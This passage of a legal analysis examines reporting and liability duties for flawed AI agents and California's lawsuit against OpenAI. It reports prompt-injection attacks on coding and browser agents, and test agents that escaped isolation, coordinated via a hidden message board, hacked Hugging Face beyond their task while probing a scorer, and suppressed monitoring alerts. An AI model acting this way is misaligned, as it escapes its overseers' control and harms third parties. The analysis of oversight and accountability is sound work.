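Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using hidden instructions to steal files through its coding agent. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. A new filter would presumably start the 14-day period even if it didn't remove the underlying weakness.

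The notifications go through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA. The company must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and anything they can do to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the company is too slow, the CSIRT may inform users itself. *Vulnerability Coordination* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) discusses the EU's category alongside the "known exploited vulnerabilities" of the United States, which CISA lists publicly.

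A researcher's demonstration does not trigger the duty to report. The Commission's FAQs give the example of a flaw that an ethical hacker reports through a bug bounty, with no sign of earlier malicious use. The flaws that Mindgard reported to Cursor, Guan to the three coding-agent companies and Zenity to Perplexity would all have been exempt for that reason. Companies and researchers may both report such flaws voluntarily, so a researcher in Mindgard's position has somewhere besides the company to report.

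As with CVE identifiers, it is unclear what counts as one prompt injection vulnerability under the Act's reporting rules. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer need not report a vulnerability if it knew before 11 September 2026 that someone was exploiting it. If an agent's susceptibility to hidden instructions is a single vulnerability, a company that saw one real attack in August 2026 would never have to report another under this rule, but if every new technique is a separate vulnerability, it might have to send warnings every week. Counting each distinct route into a product, such as calendar invitations or code comments, would be a reasonable compromise, but no authority has adopted it.

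A second duty partly closes this gap because it concerns events. Companies must report any severe incident that affects a product's security, on the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, and submit a final report one month after the 72-hour notification. An incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect sensitive data or important functions, or if it has put or could put malicious code on a user's system. A tampered release like the one that reached Cline's users would almost certainly qualify. The malicious extension that Cursor found in its marketplace in October 2026 may have qualified too. The Act doesn't make notifications public, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company has sent one.

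These rules don't fit jailbreaks well. Someone who jailbreaks an agent on his own computer owns the system, so he does it with the owner's permission. If he then uses the agent to break into a hospital, the hospital has suffered an incident, but the agent's maker probably has no actively exploited vulnerability to report.

### Liability for damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software however the company supplies it, so it does cover the website chatbot.

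Under the old rules, a court judged a product as it was on the day it went on sale. Freshfields explains that a manufacturer that can still update a product now generally remains responsible for defects that arise later, including those caused by its failure to supply a security update. This clearly matters for a bug like Cursor's, but its effect on model-level flaws is less certain because the claimant would have to identify an update that would have helped.

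Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence looks hopeless for prompt injection, which OpenAI has publicly called unlikely ever to be fully solved. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim either. The manufacturer could still argue that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and a clear warning would help. But according to the directive's recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

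The main limit is the kind of damage covered. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally, but not for a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss alone. If a hidden instruction made an agent delete a woman's only copies of her family photographs, she might have a claim, but if it made the agent send them to a stranger, she would probably have to rely on data protection law.

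### The AI Act's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of them. Developers of these models must test them against attack, reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The recitals mention circumvention of safety measures as well as model theft, so a universal jailbreak is relevant to these duties. An ordinary prompt injection in a calendar app is probably too minor to fall under them.

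These developers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice for these developers sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An unfixed flaw that has harmed nobody does not count, but a hijacked agent leaking thousands of people's medical records might, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

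The AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. If the Cyber Resilience Act also covers such a system, the system counts as meeting those requirements when it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection required. Most coding and browser agents are probably not high-risk under the AI Act.

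### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition has four parts. Two cover death or bodily injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by the developer losing control of the model. Another covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The last applies when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this,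 in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An unfixed agent flaw that has caused no disaster doesn't trigger SB 53's reporting duty, and neither would most successful attacks. If an attacker used Comet to steal the passwords from a thousand people's password managers, Perplexity wouldn't have to report it under SB 53 unless the losses were enormous. A company that only builds an agent on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under the law anyway.

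New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so its reporting threshold is much the same, though its deadline is shorter. Neither state requires developers to tell users about an incident. Both laws were meant for catastrophes and leave ordinary agent flaws to other laws.

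### What the Federal Trade Commission has punished

The most relevant US law for those flaws is the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission (FTC) has used it against companies that ignored known flaws or exaggerated their security. Most of these cases ended in settlements, which bind only the company concerned, and none involved an AI agent.

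The FTC's 2016 case against the router maker ASUS is probably the closest to the disputes over agents. ASUS had advertised its routers as protection against hackers. The FTC alleged that the company was slow to fix flaws researchers had reported and didn't warn customers about them. It also alleged that ASUS's update tool wrongly showed some customers' software as up to date. Hackers gained access to the storage devices of more than 12,900 customers. ASUS agreed to undergo independent audits for 20 years and to notify customers about updates or other ways to protect themselves.

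Two earlier FTC cases concerned how companies handle security reports. In 2013 the FTC faulted the phone maker HTC for having no process to receive reports from outside researchers, and for software that let apps borrow permissions the user had never given them. The flaw that let other browser extensions send instructions to Claude was similar to this permissions flaw. The FTC's 2014 complaint against the ticket seller Fandango said the company's system had mistaken a researcher's warning for a password request and answered it automatically, an experience similar to Mindgard's.

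Oracle told users that updating Java would keep them secure, but the update left some older, vulnerable versions on their computers. The FTC treated this as deception in 2015, and Oracle had to tell users about the old versions and help remove them. The case lends some support to Guan's complaint about customers who had pinned a vulnerable version, though Anthropic, unlike Oracle, had not told those customers they were secure.

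The FTC had less success against D-Link, another maker of routers and cameras, which it sued in 2017 over basic security flaws. A federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone whose data had been stolen, but he let several deception claims continue. D-Link settled in 2019. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show an actual or likely substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the product's benefits. That may be difficult to show when an agent's flaw has no known victims.

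Deception is easier to prove, but a claim depends on what the company has said. OpenAI and Anthropic warned their customers plainly about prompt injection, and those warnings protect the companies as well as their users. A company would be at greater risk if it called the problem fixed after blocking one attack, or kept advertising a low attack success rate after a harder test had produced a much higher one. California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI could show how far a state can go beyond such cases.

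### The duties compared

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must users be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited flaws | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | National CSIRT and ENISA | Yes, those affected, and all users where appropriate |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incidents | Actual or possible serious effect on the product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the 72-hour notification | National CSIRT and ENISA | Yes, those affected, and all users where appropriate |
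| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerability handling (from 11 December 2027) | A vulnerability that poses a risk | Without delay | Users and the public, once an update is available | Yes, with the update |
| Product Liability Directive | Injury, or damage to property or private data, from a defective product | No reporting deadline | The injured person, who can claim compensation | No separate duty, though warnings affect liability |
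| AI Act, models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in an emergency | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
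| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive conduct | None | None; the FTC can investigate and sue | Sometimes, if silence would mislead them or an order requires it |

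## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack on Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models. Agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the site in July, though nobody had ordered them to. The state's lawyers are relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances that long predate AI agents. The case could matter to companies that sell flawed agents, even though it doesn't concern a product flaw, because much of it depends on what a company must do once its staff have seen signs of danger.

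### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent attacks software to retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks were impossible. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

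METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the hidden answer, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused.

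According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents got into OpenAI's own systems in the same month and could read 956 stored secrets.

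OpenAI chose the model, the task, the test environment and the safeguards. No outsider planted instructions for the agents, whereas Zenity did so for Comet, so OpenAI has no attacker to blame. Hugging Face, the victim, had no part in the test and therefore had no warning to read or setting to change.

### The safeguards and the earlier warnings

The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service. But OpenAI had switched off several protections that it gives its customers, including classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this on 21 July, when it first publicly disclosed its role in the attack.

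OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the test. A safeguard that makes a model refuse would spoil a test of its hacking ability, but a monitor can simply alert someone, so leaving it off is harder to justify. OpenAI later calculated that its monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That calculation used the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the attack, so it may overstate what was possible in July.

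OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble as early as late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it had identified. It resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents began getting out again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

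According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know the message board existed or understand its importance. METR did not check this because the May incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside the scope of its work.

### What the state alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new flaws and attack computers unaided, and sometimes behaved deceptively or destructively to finish a task. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed the models' safeguards and tested them in an environment they could escape, and its staff then ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. Bonta adds that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it can't easily claim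 that this one was a surprise.

Bonta describes a duty to develop and test powerful models with enough safeguards and monitoring to protect the public. He relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments, and Bonta calls those assurances misleading. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, says he also accuses OpenAI of failing to run the continuous monitoring called for in its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

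The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that interferes with rights a whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments.

Bonta also presents the attack as one of many incidents. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but the difference between the two numbers could help Bonta argue that OpenAI misled the public.

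California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the danger, return any money it obtained improperly, and give up profits from the violations. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million users whom both had misled, the penalty would be $5 billion. Courts have wide discretion over how to count violations, so the total is unpredictable. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could easily matter more than the penalty.

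### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state appeared to be singling out his company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

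Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In November, four non-profits sued both companies, along with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But OpenAI may not gain much from pointing to other companies, because a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 American case, the owners of two tugboats lost their cargo barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. The court held the owners responsible even though few tugs carried such radios.

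The two sides also disagree about who noticed the attack first. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August that its own security tool raised an alert on 19 July and that its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day. Either way, OpenAI learned of the attack roughly a week after it happened, and after Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July.

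On 22 November, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days to answer a complaint after receiving it, so the court is unlikely to decide anything important before 2027.

### Foreseeability and reasonable care

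Bonta's argument uses the main ideas of negligence law, although neither of California's claims is for negligence, the usual ground for suing over carelessness. People harmed by a known flaw in an agent would probably rely on the same ideas. They would have to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused their harm. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida, unlike California, included a negligence claim when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June.

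Harm is foreseeable if a sensible person in the company's position would have expected that general kind of harm, even if they couldn't have predicted exactly how it would happen. A builder who leaves a hole in the pavement unlit can foresee that somebody will fall in, even if he can't foresee that the person will be chasing a dog. The agents used a flaw nobody knew about, but that doesn't help OpenAI much, because the general danger was that agents told to break into software would break out of their test. OpenAI can reply that almost any accident looks predictable afterwards, and that the court should judge the company by what it knew on 7 July, when it had closed the known routes.

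Reasonable care means the precautions a careful company would have taken, which depends partly on their cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a company should take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose monitoring the test would have cost $200,000, the chance of a serious breakout was 5%, and the loss would have been $20 million. The expected loss is then $1 million. A monitor that prevented only half of all breakouts would save $500,000 on average, which is more than it cost, so a careful company would have paid for it.

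These figures are invented, and courts rarely have reliable ones. But OpenAI was already running a monitor on much of its other work, so the extra burden was presumably small. The loss also has to include harm to third parties such as Hugging Face, or companies would have little reason to spend money protecting them.

### How an internal record can help or hurt a company

A written record of a known weakness can show that the harm was foreseeable. The alert of 27 June weakens OpenAI's defense because its staff worked out that agents were moving around the network and let the test continue. The alert would be less damaging if they had written down a good reason at the time. The repairs of early July help the defense because OpenAI took the service offline and told the service's maker about the flaw before restarting the tests. A judge might see that as careful work, but might also think that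 OpenAI repaired one flaw without asking why its agents had been looking for flaws at all.

It may not matter that the leaders hadn't heard about the message board, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs. The same reasoning would apply to a bug report, so Cursor could not defend itself by showing that Mindgard's findings never reached the right engineer.

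Small differences in wording can also matter. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI admitted only that a faster response was possible in the report, but came close to admitting in the blog post that it had fallen short of reasonable care.

A record of a known flaw doesn't have to hurt a company that sells agents. Anthropic's published attack rates for its Chrome extension prove that it knew about prompt injection, but also that it measured the problem and acted on it. Anthropic would find it harder to defend closing Manifold's report before the flaw was gone.

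Keeping fewer records is a poor solution. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A company that destroys evidence after such a demand risks penalties, and the court may assume the missing records were damaging.

### Whether liability discourages companies from admitting flaws

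Lawsuits like California's might lead companies to disclose less. Bonta relies heavily on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and a later research report in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer could conclude that OpenAI would have been safer publishing neither. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggested the same fear of legal risk as one reason some companies may ignore jailbreak reports.

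METR's researchers felt a similar pressure. They wrote that they knew their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Their concern shows that the possible consequences for a company can affect what the public reads, though it was not specifically about lawsuits.

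However, silence has also hurt OpenAI in this case. Bonta objects that it didn't disclose some incidents, and accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If OpenAI had published all 80 incidents, he would have had more examples to cite but a weaker argument that the company had misled people.

Liability also gives companies a reason to fix flaws quickly, because each week of delay after a credible warning is harder to explain. After the attack, OpenAI told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It announced this rule before California sued, though state attorneys general were already demanding that it keep its records. The law may have influenced the rule, but OpenAI also had good reason to be frightened by what its agents had done.

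Much depends on whether liability requires that a company actually knew of a danger or only that it should have known. Negligence law uses the second test, so a company gains little by ignoring security reports. A test of actual knowledge is easier to exploit. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a public nuisance ruling against three companies over lead paint, because they had promoted it for use in homes while actually knowing the danger. If courts applied that test strictly to AI companies, one that never read its security reports might do better than one that read them and acted slowly. Judges can limit this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

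AI companies disagree about how much protection from liability they need. Illinois's SB 3444, proposed in 2026, would shield developers of the largest models from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. If liability were clearly stopping companies from being open about flaws, one might expect both to support the bill. Their disagreement is only weak evidence against that, since each company also had commercial and political reasons for its position.

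Under SB 3444, a company could earn protection by publishing general reports, without having to answer a researcher or fix the flaws she found. Because recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, the bill could even give companies a new reason not to learn about risks. It would not have protected OpenAI in this case, because the damage to Hugging Face was far below a catastrophe.

California's rules of evidence already provide a narrower protection. Nobody can use repairs a company made after an accident to prove it was careless beforehand, so OpenAI's new monitoring rules shouldn't count against it as an admission. The protection doesn't cover warnings the company received beforehand, such as the alert of 27 June.

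Legislators could build on this by reducing penalties for a company that promptly acknowledges a report, fixes or contains the flaw, and warns the people at risk. Outsiders could check most of those steps from the researcher's correspondence and the public advisory. Liability seems more likely to help than to harm, as long as it depends on how a company responded to a flaw and not simply on whether it knew. A broad shield from liability would mostly benefit companies that had done nothing about the flaw.

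### Which findings would apply to other agents

A trial court's decision would not bind other courts, and a settlement would bind only OpenAI and California. But other states are looking at the same events, and Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August. Those states' lawyers could reuse some of the reasoning from California's case in cases about agent products.

If the court finds that the attack was foreseeable even though the flaw was new, a company whose agent fell for a prompt injection could not easily defend itself by saying it had never seen the attacker's wording. If the court finds that OpenAI "knew" whatever its May team and on-call staff knew, that would matter to every company that runs a bug bounty. If it finds that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were deceptive, other developers should check whether they run the safeguards they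 advertise.

A ruling that OpenAI owed a duty of care to strangers could also affect jailbreak cases, since the victims are usually strangers. Public nuisance is less likely to be useful in ordinary cases, because one user's stolen email doesn't interfere with a right that the whole community shares. A flaw that let attackers into thousands of companies at once might interfere with such a right.

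Other findings would probably apply only to this case. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for a test, so a finding that it should have monitored that test more closely would do little to establish how well a finished product must resist hidden instructions. Hugging Face also got nothing from the test and had accepted no risk, whereas customers get some benefit from a browser agent and can accept part of the risk if the company explains it properly.

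This case is also easier for the state because no outside attacker was involved. When someone hijacks an agent, the company can argue that the attacker alone is responsible because his crime came between its mistake and the victim's loss. That argument generally fails if the crime was foreseeable and the company should have guarded against it. OpenAI would struggle to call prompt injection unforeseeable after warning Atlas users about it at launch. The court would find it harder to decide whether OpenAI had done enough to limit what the attacker could reach.
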